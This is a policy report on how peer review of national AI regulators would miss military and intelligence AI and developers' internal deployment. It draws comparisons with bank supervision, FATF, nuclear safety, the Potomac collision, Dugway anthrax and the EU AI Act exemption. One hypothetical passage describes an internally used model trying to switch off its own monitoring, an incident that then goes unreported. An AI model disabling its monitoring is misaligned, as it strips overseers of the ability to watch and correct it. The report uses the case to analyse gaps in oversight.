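# What peer review of national AI regulators misses: military programmes and AI used inside developers

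## What a review of a national AI regulator examines

Peer review of national AI regulators is a form of international oversight that has been proposed but not yet tried. Officials or experts from several states would visit another state, read its AI laws, question its regulator's staff and publish a judgement on whether its regulation works. They would leave oversight of individual AI systems, and of the companies that build them, to the national authorities. States already submit to similar reviews in banking, civil aviation and anti-money laundering.

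The regulator under review is normally a civilian public body that oversees AI under ordinary law and has no authority over defence or intelligence agencies. It may also know little about internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before release or without any release. Reviewers who look only at the regulator have the same two limits. How much that matters depends on how much of the risk from frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) lies in defence and intelligence agencies and in internal deployment.

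Political interest in an international arrangement for AI rose in the second half of 2026. In September the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and suggested exploring a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, welcomed the testing but doubted the institution, preferring to build expertise in many countries first. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to set up a framework for AI risk by 2027, backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). "Verification" and "oversight" could mean that outsiders examine AI systems or that they examine the people who regulate them.

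### Reviewing a regime and inspecting a system

A regime-level review is an outside assessment of a country's laws, regulator and procedures. It is a peer review when officials or experts from other states carry it out. In *Peer Review*, a study of practice at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Pagani defines the method as the systematic examination of a state's performance by other states, intended to help it improve its policies.

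System-level inspection, the direct examination of a particular model, data centre or company, belongs to a different tradition, arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a possible AI treaty modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, with a verification body authorised to carry out inspections across the signatory states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that verification for AI could require on-site inspections and access to code and data centres.

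A peer reviewer asks whether the regulator is allowed to demand a developer's training records and whether it has ever done so, while an inspector demands the records themselves.

Researchers already grade countries on their regulatory regimes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers based partly on their rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The top tier requires rules, permissions, oversight and traceability, plus some regulatory action. A country can reach that tier without anyone testing how an agent behaves.

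### The chain from reviewer to system

Reviewers assess a regulator, the regulator oversees developers, and developers manage their systems. Developers tell the regulator only some of what they know, and the regulator passes only some of that on to reviewers, so it makes sense to start with developers, who know the most about the systems.

The developer holds nearly everything: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), training records, logs, test results, and the engineers' own sense of what went wrong. The regulator gets part of this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sketches what a licensing law might require. Before building a model using more than a set amount of computing (for example, 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations), a firm would file details of the training procedure, data and hardware.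 The firm or a third party would evaluate the risks, and the regulator could check that the project ran on the declared hardware. AI firms and large data centres would also need licences.

The reviewer, in turn, sees only part of what the regulator has. Bank supervision is a well-documented example. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2024) publishes the Basel Core Principles, 29 standards for bank supervisors, with instructions for assessing countries against them. Assessors read the laws, regulations and policies. They also ask for more sensitive documents, such as the supervisor's self-assessment, its internal guidelines and, "where possible", its assessments of individual banks. Those assessments are the sample files, and they are the closest a reviewer gets to an actual bank. The supervisor can withhold them if the law requires it, although BIS notes that ad hoc arrangements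 often solve the problem. If assessors don't receive information they need, they should record this and how it affects the accuracy of their assessment. They must also confirm that the supervisor has the relevant powers and uses them.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, runs peer reviews in the strict sense. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* treats FATF as a precedent for AI. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, a review takes up to 18 months. Assessors from other countries spend about four months checking the country's laws against FATF's forty recommendations, then visit to find out whether the measures work. The country has no say in choosing the assessors and no vote when the other members discuss the result. In February 2026, FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy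 and Singapore (FATF, 2026).

FATF puts the burden of proof on the country under review. Assessors may request documents, "redacted if necessary" (FATF's *5th Round Procedures*), and they sign confidentiality agreements before seeing any. Because a country gets no credit without evidence, assessors have some leverage over secrecy, but only on matters the standards cover. If the standards for AI regulators exclude military programmes, a state does not have to provide evidence about them.

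The International Monetary Fund's assessment of United States bank supervision in October and November 2014 shows how deep such a review can go. The assessors had worked at the Australian regulator, the Swedish central bank and the Bank of England. According to the IMF's *Detailed Assessment of Observance on the Basel Core Principles* (2015), the three federal banking agencies wrote a self-assessment, answered further questionnaires and opened their supervisory files and systems. The team found weaknesses. Guidance on one kind of interest-rate risk dated from 1996, and supervisors set no limits on that risk even though exposure was high. The team did not assess state regulators' work or the supervision of credit unions. The agencies cooperated about as fully as a review can expect, but the IMF still warned readers not to treat the assessment as an analysis of the state of the banks.

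A reviewer of an AI regulator with equally good access could read the statute, count the regulator's engineers, trace how staff handle an incident report and open a few case files. That reviewer would not run the model, read its logs or learn of a test that the developer never reported. Suppose engineers at a company find that a model they use internally has tried to switch off its own monitoring. If they mention this in two lines of a summary that the regulator files, a reviewer who samples ten files might not pick that one. If they tell nobody, the regulator will have no file on the incident, and its records will look the same as if nothing had happened.

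A peer review assumes there is a regulator worth reviewing, and in many countries there is little to review. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only the European Union had binding, economy-wide AI law in all four areas studied. Japan and Kenya covered all four without any binding law. The United States had still not settled the design of a frontier AI regulator in July 2026, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that industry and government might soon converge on a model from the securities business.

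Many governments have an AI safety institute, either instead of a regulator or alongside one. These institutes test advanced models but usually have no power to block them. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Peer reviewers could judge the skill of its staff and the quality of its methods, but they would find little enforcement to judge because companies can leave the agreements.

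### A body that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues propose an institution for regime-level review, an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The organization would develop standards with national regulators, then check whether each country's legislature has written them into law and whether its authorities can reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the check to cover results as well as statutes, following the FATF model.

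Certification would matter because participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In a stronger version, a state would have to write those trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes a collective effort that each government would rather leave to the others, but here the punishment would follow by default unless governments acted to stop it.

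The organization stays away from companies, except that a small state without the means to build a regulator could ask it to monitor firms on the state's behalf. That would be system-level inspection, but the countries with the most advanced developers are the least likely to request it.

States would accept this more readily than they would accept inspectors, mainly because it protects secrets. Someone who checks a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety is likely to learn how its makers built it, and Trager and colleagues think that if an international body did the checking, technical knowledge would probably leak through it. Governments with weaker AI industries might join to collect such knowledge, as scholars believe happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under certification, the domestic regulator acts as a "firewall" because the international body examines the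 regulator and does not see the firm's secrets.

Two other reasons to prefer this scheme are that each government keeps its choice of regulatory method and that a national agency can act on a violation without waiting for the UN Security Council. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, adds that the scheme needs no treaty. But *Governing dual-use technologies* ties states' tolerance for invasive inspection to how dangerous they think the technology is, so a serious accident could change their preference.

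The record in other industries is better evidence that states will join such a scheme than that the danger shrinks once they do. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they add in a footnote that trends in money laundering itself are inherently hard to measure. A regime-level review assesses a country's regulation, and the firewall that makes the scheme acceptable to a government with secrets also keeps reviewers from seeing evidence about the AI systems themselves.

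### Why the proposal starts with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues write that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between armies can push states into worse risks than competition between firms does. They want governments to pursue military regulation in parallel with civilian regulation, but they give three reasons for putting civilian AI first.

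The first reason is that private firms lead AI development. In 2022 industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models, and by the estimates they cite, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI that year, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. They therefore expect serious risks to arise first in the civilian domain, though they say the private sector leads "at least for now". This is the only one of their reasons that concerns where the danger is. It is also the one that could stop holding over time, if the state effort grows or armies adopt what the firms build.

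The proposal seemed feasible when the paper was written because every leading AI state was discussing domestic rules, and aviation, shipping and finance offered working models for the international part. That optimism has proved more justified in the European Union, which now has a binding law, than in the United States, which was still discussing what kind of regulator to have three years after the paper.

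Finally, arms control is slow and often fails. An agreement on military AI would probably take prolonged effort, and Trager and colleagues see no reason for civilian rules to wait for it. This is a strong reason to start with civilian rules, but it provides no assurance about military AI in the meantime.

The proposal relies on civilian regulation to influence military AI indirectly. Its reasoning is that military technology usually rests on civilian components and supply chains, so rules that make the civilian product safer may make the military one safer too. Civilian safety standards could also become the de facto standard for military systems. Regulators would gain experience with monitoring techniques that others could later adapt. If the new organization keeps a register of AI chips, that could also help future efforts to govern non-civilian AI.

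The supply-chain argument is the most convincing of these, at least for an army that buys a commercial model and uses it largely unchanged. It is weaker if the army retrains the model or asks for fewer safeguards. The hope that civilian safety rules will become de facto standards for militaries is not backed by any example, and commanders have reasons to want exceptions.

### Two tests for what counts as civilian

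Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, but they distinguish civilian from non-civilian AI in two different ways. Their formal definition, in a footnote to the introduction, depends on who built the system. A system is non-civilian only if it was built "under the direct authority of the state" for a sensitive purpose, with armies and intelligence services given as examples. In the next sentence of the main text, they instead distinguish by use, arguing for separate civilian and military governance "where the distinction is based on the application context of the technology".

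For many systems the two tests agree. They come apart where a system changes hands.

| System | Builder test | Use test |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot sold to the public | Civilian | Civilian |
| The same commercial model, used by an army to plan operations | Civilian | Military |
| Model built by a defence agency, later used by a health ministry | Not civilian | Civilian |
| Model built by an intelligence service for its own analysts | Not civilian | Intelligence |
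| Commercial model used only inside the company that built it | Civilian | Civilian |

The two lines are probably unintended, because restatements of the scope elsewhere depend on who built the system. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, excludes systems "built by states for military or intelligence purposes", and Harack's slides repeat the formal definition. Even the builder test is ambiguous when a private contractor trains a model to an intelligence agency's order, because the wording doesn't make clear whether the contractor built it under the state's direct authority.

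The choice between the builder test and the use test affects what a peer reviewer can examine. The licensing sketch would require data centre operators to track and report when customers use frontier models for high-risk purposes. On a literal reading of the builder test, those reports could include an army that runs a commercial model in a commercial data centre, and a peer reviewer could ask how the regulator handled them. Under the use test, the same activity leaves the regulator's remit as soon as the army starts using the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

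Internal deployment at a private company counts as civilian under both tests, so the definition of "civilian" does not explain why a regulator would know nothing about it.

### Three reasons why facts stay out of a review

A legal exclusion is a gap that exists because the regulator has no authority over an activity. The usual cause is a national-security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or intelligence activity out of a law's scope. Reviewers can find such a clause by reading the statute, but what they may do about it is limited, as it is in banking. Some countries have unsupervised lenders outside the banking system that behave much like banks. BIS does not let assessors grade these lenders, because the standards concern banks, but the report should at least mention their effect on supervised banks. AI reviewers could likewise note when a defence ministry runs frontier models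 outside the regulator's authority.

Reviewers would have to avoid grading military use of frontier models "not applicable". The Bank for International Settlements reserves that grade for activities that supervisors know about and could act on, and that have no realistic chance of growing into a risk. Military use would fail at least the last condition.

A visibility gap exists when the regulator has authority over an activity but lacks the facts to use it. The law may let the regulator question a developer about any model, released or not, but require the developer to report only at release. The regulator then has to learn of an unreleased model some other way before it can ask about it. Such a gap is harder to find than a missing power because the statute looks complete. A good reviewer finds it by checking which reports arrive, how often they arrive, and what the regulator's staff would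 need to know that no report contains.

Secrecy about the state's own testing is a different problem, because someone in government has the facts. An intelligence agency or an AI safety institute has tested the model and recorded the results, but the state withholds them from the reviewers and perhaps from its own civilian regulator. The remedy would have to be an agreement about who may read the results, such as closed briefings for a few vetted people, since a wider statute or a new reporting duty for companies would not help. Trager and colleagues discuss such access measures and still expect states at the technological frontier to refuse in some cases. The confidentiality rules at FATF and in banking cover mostly financial and commercial material, and there is no strong reason to think they would extend to classified test results.

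One system can fall into all of these gaps at different times. A company may use a new model internally for months without telling the regulator, an intelligence agency may test it in secret before release, and an army may then use it under an exemption.

The IMF team that reviewed American bank supervision noticed that supervisors did not collect figures for each bank without its subsidiaries, so they might be unable to tell whether a bank had enough capital on its own. The team could not identify which banks would have failed that check, but it could say that the omission mattered little in practice, because other information showed that the subsidiaries tended to be small. A peer reviewer can likewise record that an AI regulator has no power over the defence ministry, or receives no reports on internal models, but would have no comparable figures from which to judge how much that power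 or those reports would have uncovered.

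## Military exclusions in nuclear, aviation and laboratory safety review

Older industries give some idea of how much a military exclusion matters, because investigators of accidents near the line between civilian and military work have had to examine both. International reviews of national nuclear power and civil aviation regulators leave out the armed forces. American laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a good comparison, because a civilian programme had authority over military sites.

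### Nuclear safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in Vienna in June 1994, is a treaty that requires peer review. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), each country must license and inspect its plants and have a regulator that has enough authority, skill and money and is separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Governments report on all this before meetings held no more than three years apart, where the others discuss the reports and ask for clarification. Each country's own regulator inspects the plants.

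These duties apply only to a "land-based civil nuclear power plant" and to related storage and treatment facilities on the same site. "Land-based" excludes reactors on submarines and ships, and "civil" excludes reactors that make material for weapons. The definition also excludes research reactors and free-standing fuel factories, many of which have no military role, so secrecy was probably not the drafters' only reason for keeping the treaty narrow. The preamble anticipates more technical work on other parts of the fuel cycle but does not mention military plants.

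A 1997 treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste draws the military boundary more carefully. It excludes material in defence programmes unless a government declares it, but its preamble calls for governments to manage that material to the same objectives. The treaty also applies once military waste has moved permanently into an exclusively civilian programme. Other governments can't check whether anyone follows the preamble, but they can ask whether a transfer has taken place.

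The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a more thorough review, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. At a government's invitation, experienced regulators from other countries spend a week or two with the national regulator. They interview its staff, watch its inspectors at work and compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards. Those standards are for facilities used for peaceful purposes, so a mission to a country with nuclear weapons can describe the civil regulator in detail and leave out every reactor and factory that serves the weapons programme.

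The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that ranks countries on nuclear security, estimated in the 2010s that a little over four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium) was outside civilian programmes. That figure covers material that thieves or bomb-makers might want, but it is a poor guide to where reactor accidents will happen. Most power reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so their fuel does not count towards the total, yet the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened at power stations. The peer reviews cover much more of the accident risk than of the weapons-usable material.

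Military sites have still had serious accidents. On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found uranium fuel burning inside one of two reactors that Britain had built to make plutonium for bombs. The operators had been heating the reactor's graphite to release energy that builds up in it under radiation. This was a routine procedure, but their instruments did not measure the temperatures inside well. They put the fire out the next day with water and by shutting off the air. By then, radioactive iodine had spread over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of it. Later estimates suggest the release may have caused around 240 cancers.

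The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran Windscale and was responsible for its safety, with no outside regulator. Sir William Penney, who led the inquiry into the fire there, also ran the Authority's weapons research. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept Penney's full report from the public, and it was not released until 1988, thirty years later. Parliament responded to the fire by creating an inspectorate for nuclear sites in 1959, but the new law exempted the Authority's sites, including Windscale. Windscale came under licence in 1971, when a state-owned company took over the plutonium works.

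Peer reviewers visiting Britain in 1960 would have found a new inspectorate with a sound statute. They could have learned from the statute's exemption that the inspectorate had no authority over Windscale, but not why the reactor there had caught fire or whether its operators had fixed the problem. The Soviet Union kept a larger accident secret for much longer. A tank of waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals eleven days before the Windscale fire, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1989.

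### Aviation

Article 3 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, limits the convention to civil aircraft. It excludes "state aircraft", which include any aircraft in military, customs or police service. The exclusion depends on how an aircraft is used, so the convention does not apply to an air force's aircraft even if airlines fly the same model.

Governments accept one duty in return, which is to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft. The convention doesn't define due regard, and nobody outside a country routinely checks whether its armed forces show it.

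The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the convention created, has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999, and the certification proposal for AI borrows from these audits. Auditors ask the national aviation authority hundreds of standard questions about its legislation, its staff and their training, how it licenses and monitors airlines, and what it does about the problems it finds. The score is the percentage of satisfactory answers, so it measures how well a government can oversee aviation rather than how often its aircraft crash. ICAO's standards also require civil air traffic services to coordinate with the military, so auditors can ask about that coordination, but they don't ask to see the military's records of near misses.

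#### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter pilot was taking an annual flying test with night vision goggles. The crew was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. The route's height limit there was 200 feet, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

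The case looks at first like an exempt military flight causing harm in regulated airspace. Civil aircraft near major American airports must broadcast their position with a system called ADS-B Out, but military aircraft on sensitive missions are exempt. The helicopter was not broadcasting, and the Pentagon considered its route sensitive.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American transport accidents, found that the missing signal made no difference. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that radar was still tracking the helicopter and that the signal would not have appreciably changed the timing of the controller's alert. The airliner had no equipment to receive the broadcast. The helicopter's crew had switched the transponder to the setting that should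 have started the broadcast, against Army procedure, probably to make themselves more visible. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) attributes the failure to broadcast to wrong settings from when the transponder was installed. An exemption makes that kind of fault harder to notice, because outsiders expect some military aircraft not to broadcast.

The board named the civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first in its statement of probable cause. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and failed to review the route regularly or act on warnings. Controllers had also come to rely on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board held the helicopter crew and the overworked control tower staff responsible as well. It also blamed the Army for failing to make sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters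 could be, which led the crew to fly too high.

Evidence of the danger had been building up for years, but the organisation flying the helicopters had almost none of it. These are the counts that Homendy gave:

| Evidence of close encounters near the airport | Count | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes and helicopters within 1,000 feet on two routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 | FAA |
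| Those within 500 feet | 348 | FAA |
| Pilots' reports of close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Shared industry and government programme |
| Automatic reports of possible risk, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 | FAA |
| Near-midair-collision reports in the Army's own systems | 0 | Army aviation brigade |

The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it had no record of how often they flew above the altitude limit. It didn't take part in the national programme for sharing safety data or ask the FAA for any. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. Helicopters often set off automatic collision warnings in airliners near the airport, but the helicopter operators were largely unaware of this. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

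The FAA had far more evidence and still missed the danger. Its staff classified none of the 874 automatic reports as a near midair collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, tower controllers proposed moving or closing the route, but their managers did neither. The controllers then suggested marking danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly on the grounds that "hotspots" referred to ground traffic.

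A peer review of the FAA might well have caught some of this. FAA rules called for an annual review of each helicopter chart, and the agency couldn't show investigators that anyone had done one for Washington. A reviewer who asked for the last three years' reviews would have found the problem quickly, but one who read only the policies might have been impressed, because the FAA's air traffic branch had a well-documented safety policy. Reviewers would also have had difficulty obtaining files. Even though the NTSB can subpoena records, Homendy complained that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information it had agreed to hand over.

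A peer review could not have examined the Army's part in the accident, and probably no outsider would have examined the Army's safety records so closely if the helicopter had not hit an airliner. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 50 recommendations. Eight went to the Army and 33 to the FAA, which roughly indicates where the investigators thought changes were needed. The collision shows that the most serious failures are not always on the exempt side. The exemption itself did no harm that night, and the worst mistakes were on the side that a peer review can examine.

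### Military laboratories under civilian authority

The United States regulates its most dangerous germs and toxins, called "select agents", through a civilian programme run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. The two agencies register and inspect the laboratories that hold these materials, whether the owner is a university, a company or the Army, and they can suspend a laboratory's registration. The programme has no legal exclusion for the military.

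On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC it had found live anthrax in a sample meant to contain only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed anthrax with radiation and supplied it to laboratories developing detectors, tests and other defences. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had prepared 86 lots between 2004 and 2015 and issued a "death certificate" for each. Staff retested the 33 lots still in stock and found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had reached 194 laboratories in all fifty states and nine foreign countries.

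Nobody fell ill, although 31 people took preventive treatment. The Army concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health.

#### What civilian authority achieved

Civilian authority proved most useful after the discovery. The company knew whom to call, and within three days everyone known to have received the same batch had been told to stop work. CDC officials then helped to trace the other recipients, including 106 laboratories that had received samples second-hand. When Army investigators found anthrax contamination outside the containment area at Dugway in August, they told the CDC, which inspected the site again. The CDC suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax on 28 August and for all select agents three days later, whereas no outside regulator had comparable power over Windscale in 1957.

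The programme had also caught Dugway breaking the rules before. Gregory Demske, a lawyer for the health department's inspector general, described two cases at a July 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016). In 2007 Dugway sent out anthrax certified as dead, even though its own test had shown live spores. The recipient's test also found live spores. In 2010 Dugway shipped more botulinum toxin than the rules allowed without registration, and then admitted to two other unauthorised shipments of the toxin.

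The inspector general could fine laboratories for such violations and had imposed 20 penalties worth $2.4 million, but none on a federal body. A fine on the Army would only move public money from one part of the government to another. Dugway got letters with instructions to examine and correct its practices. The 2007 case, which ended with a letter, was an almost exact warning of what came to light in 2015.

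#### What inspectors missed

The rules required any laboratory, military or civilian, to register if it held even one live anthrax spore, but exempted those whose spores were all dead. In practice, the regulator left it to the laboratory that killed the spores to show that its material was exempt. The Army's investigators pointed out that no practical test could prove this, because being certain that a batch contains no live spores requires testing all of it, which uses it up. If a batch contains ten live spores and the laboratory tests a random twentieth of it, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

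CDC inspectors visited Dugway but did not check the method used to kill the spores. According to the U.S. Army, inspections took place every two or three years, and laboratories prepared extensively and tended to reduce their work with select agents beforehand. Inspectors read the written procedures and checked that the building was clean and sound, but they did not review the production protocols. An international peer review would have the same weaknesses, because it would also be announced in advance, take place every few years and concentrate on written procedures.

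Dugway also failed to act on its own evidence. Daniel Sosin of the CDC told the House committee that live anthrax had kept growing in production runs after radiation, and that staff had routinely sent those runs back for another dose. He thought they should have recognised this as a sign that the method's safety margin was too small. Army investigators also found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the records behind the death certificates. A regulator that relies on those records can't fully see what happens in the laboratory, however much legal authority it has.

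The Defense Department had another warning in 2014, when the CDC may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, but it did not ask its laboratories to check how they killed their spores. Marcia Crosse of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, told the committee that four military laboratories were killing anthrax by four different methods, under four chains of command with no communication between them. The GAO had recommended a single federal body to oversee high-containment laboratories, but nobody had set one up.

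GAO kept finding problems afterwards. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* found that the select agent programme still had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents, and repeated an earlier judgement that federal oversight was "fragmented and self-policing". By March 2018 the Defense Department reported that it had carried out 18 of the Army investigation's 35 recommendations and was working on the other 17. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) notes that the department had no way yet to measure whether any of the changes worked.

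Extending a civilian regulator's authority to the military would help, but probably less than its supporters hope. At Dugway, that authority made the response much faster and let the regulator halt the work. But customers, rather than the regulator, discovered the live spores in the 2007 shipment and in 2015 by testing samples.

### What carries over to AI

All these cases suggest that peer reviewers should look closely at where civilian and military activity meet. Even if an AI regulator has no authority over the army, reviewers can ask whether the army tells it when a model fails in a way that could also affect civilian users, whether the regulator passes warnings to the army, and for examples of both. In Washington, the Army would have learned through a working exchange how often its helicopters were setting off alarms in airliners. Reviewers could ask these questions without seeing classified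 information.

Outsiders are less able to detect failures in military AI than in these other fields. Radar tracked the helicopter whether or not it was broadcasting its position, and a company with ordinary laboratory equipment could grow live anthrax from a supposedly dead sample. AI has no equivalent of radar, so someone harmed by a military decision may never learn that a model contributed to it, and a civilian regulator that heard of the case would need the army's records to find out. Windscale is a closer comparison than the collision in this respect, although its iodine landed on farms, where scientists could measure it.

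The biggest difference is that software is easy to copy. A tonne of plutonium is in one place at a time, and moving it takes lorries, guards and paperwork, so the waste treaty can have a rule for material that moves permanently from military to civilian hands. A model's weights can run in a public product and on a classified network at the same time. A treaty that applied only after a permanent transfer would miss most of this sharing.

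When a civilian regulator or an AI safety institute tests a commercial model, the results are also evidence about any identical copy that the army uses. An inspection of a civil power station, by contrast, could never have revealed much about the military reactors at Windscale. But the test results become a less reliable guide to the army's copy once the army alters it, and the civilian regulator may not know about the change. A peer reviewer could then read a good test report that no longer describes how the army's copy behaves.

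Technology can also pass from military to civilian use. A contractor might reuse lessons from a military version in a commercial product, or someone might steal the modified weights and publish them. After Dugway, officials could list the laboratories that had received live anthrax because each sample had been sent by parcel to a known address. But anyone who has a leaked model can copy it again, so nobody could list every recipient or be sure that every copy was gone.

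Because AI models can be copied, it is also hard to produce an AI equivalent of the four-fifths estimate for nuclear material. Counting models would not work, because civilian and military users may share the same model. Counting chips would be more promising, but a data centre can switch from civilian to military work without any visible change. To measure how much AI activity lies outside a regulator's authority, reviewers would have to look at who uses the models and for what, and military users have the most reason to keep that secret.

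## How AI laws and treaties exclude defence and intelligence

The clauses that exclude defence and intelligence from AI laws and treaties are usually public, even when the activities they cover are secret. These clauses vary in what they exclude, and most let a government or company decide, at least at first, whether its own activity is exempt.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop AI and market it or put it into use under their own name, and some on deployers, who use AI in their work. Article 2(3) contains the national-security exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the exemption, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

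Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act protects member states' authority over national security. It exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that are not marketed or put into service in the EU if their output is used there only for those purposes, as when a foreign company analyses images for a European army.

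The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force must make it comply with the Act, because law enforcement is not an exempt purpose, but the Act does not apply to the army's use of it. Both points come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes that guide how courts read the Act. The recital also exempts the military use of a system marketed for civilians, modified or not.

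The Act's exemption therefore depends on how a system is used rather than on its builder. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a plain-language summary, could mislead a reviewer about this because it describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. That description implies that the Act covers an army's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot, but the Act exempts that use.

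The exemption grew during the negotiations. The Commission's original proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the civil-society legal group ECNL. The final text adds defence and national security, which extends the exemption to the intelligence services. The exemption also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a contractor who analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence agency is exempt, like the agency's own staff.

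That treatment of contractors may conflict with earlier case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on governments that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for national security. It held that EU law applies when a government imposes such duties on private companies, and that only purely governmental activity falls outside it. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues that the Act ignores this distinction and that the Court could one day narrow the exemption. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities have to police the exemption, and she expects countries to do so differently.

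EU law exempts national security but doesn't clearly define it. The EU Court of Justice has described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, but EU law defines public security, which is not exempt, in similar terms. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can't apply this distinction when it puts a system on the market, because it doesn't yet know what threats its customers will face. Critics fear that governments will use the uncertainty to stretch the exemption to border control.

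#### When a military system moves to civilian use

Under Recital 24, an exempt system comes within the Act as soon as someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The organisation using it must then make it comply, unless it already does. For example, if a city borrows an army's crowd-monitoring system for a festival, the city is responsible for the system's compliance.

The city may find this difficult, because the developers had no duty under the Act to assess the system's risks or document its training data, and any records they kept may be classified. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a check at this stage comes too late for regulators to examine fully how the developers built the system. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military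 AI is ungoverned, because procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. Those standards safeguard the army, but they don't necessarily test whether a system meets civilian legal requirements, such as having training data that represents the people it will be used on.

The regulator may also never learn that a military system has moved into civilian use. Besliu describes two projects that the EU pays for through its defence fund: FaRADAI, which received €18 million for AI that can work with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Companies involved in both also develop technology with civilian uses, yet no EU institution has the authority to track the systems after the projects end. The regulator gains authority over a system on the first day of civilian use, but nobody has to tell the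 regulator that this use has begun.

### One model in three versions

A company might train a frontier model, sell it to the public across the EU, and tune a copy for a defence ministry, which then runs it on a classified network. The AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, such as a chat product built on a model.

Under the EU's AI Act, the public version carries duties for both the model and the chat product. The company must keep technical documentation on the model and give information to firms that build on it. Each of these duties has its own annex, listed in the Act's contents as published by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. The company must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because a frontier model would normally count as posing "systemic risk", the company must test it, reduce serious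 risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The chat product must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

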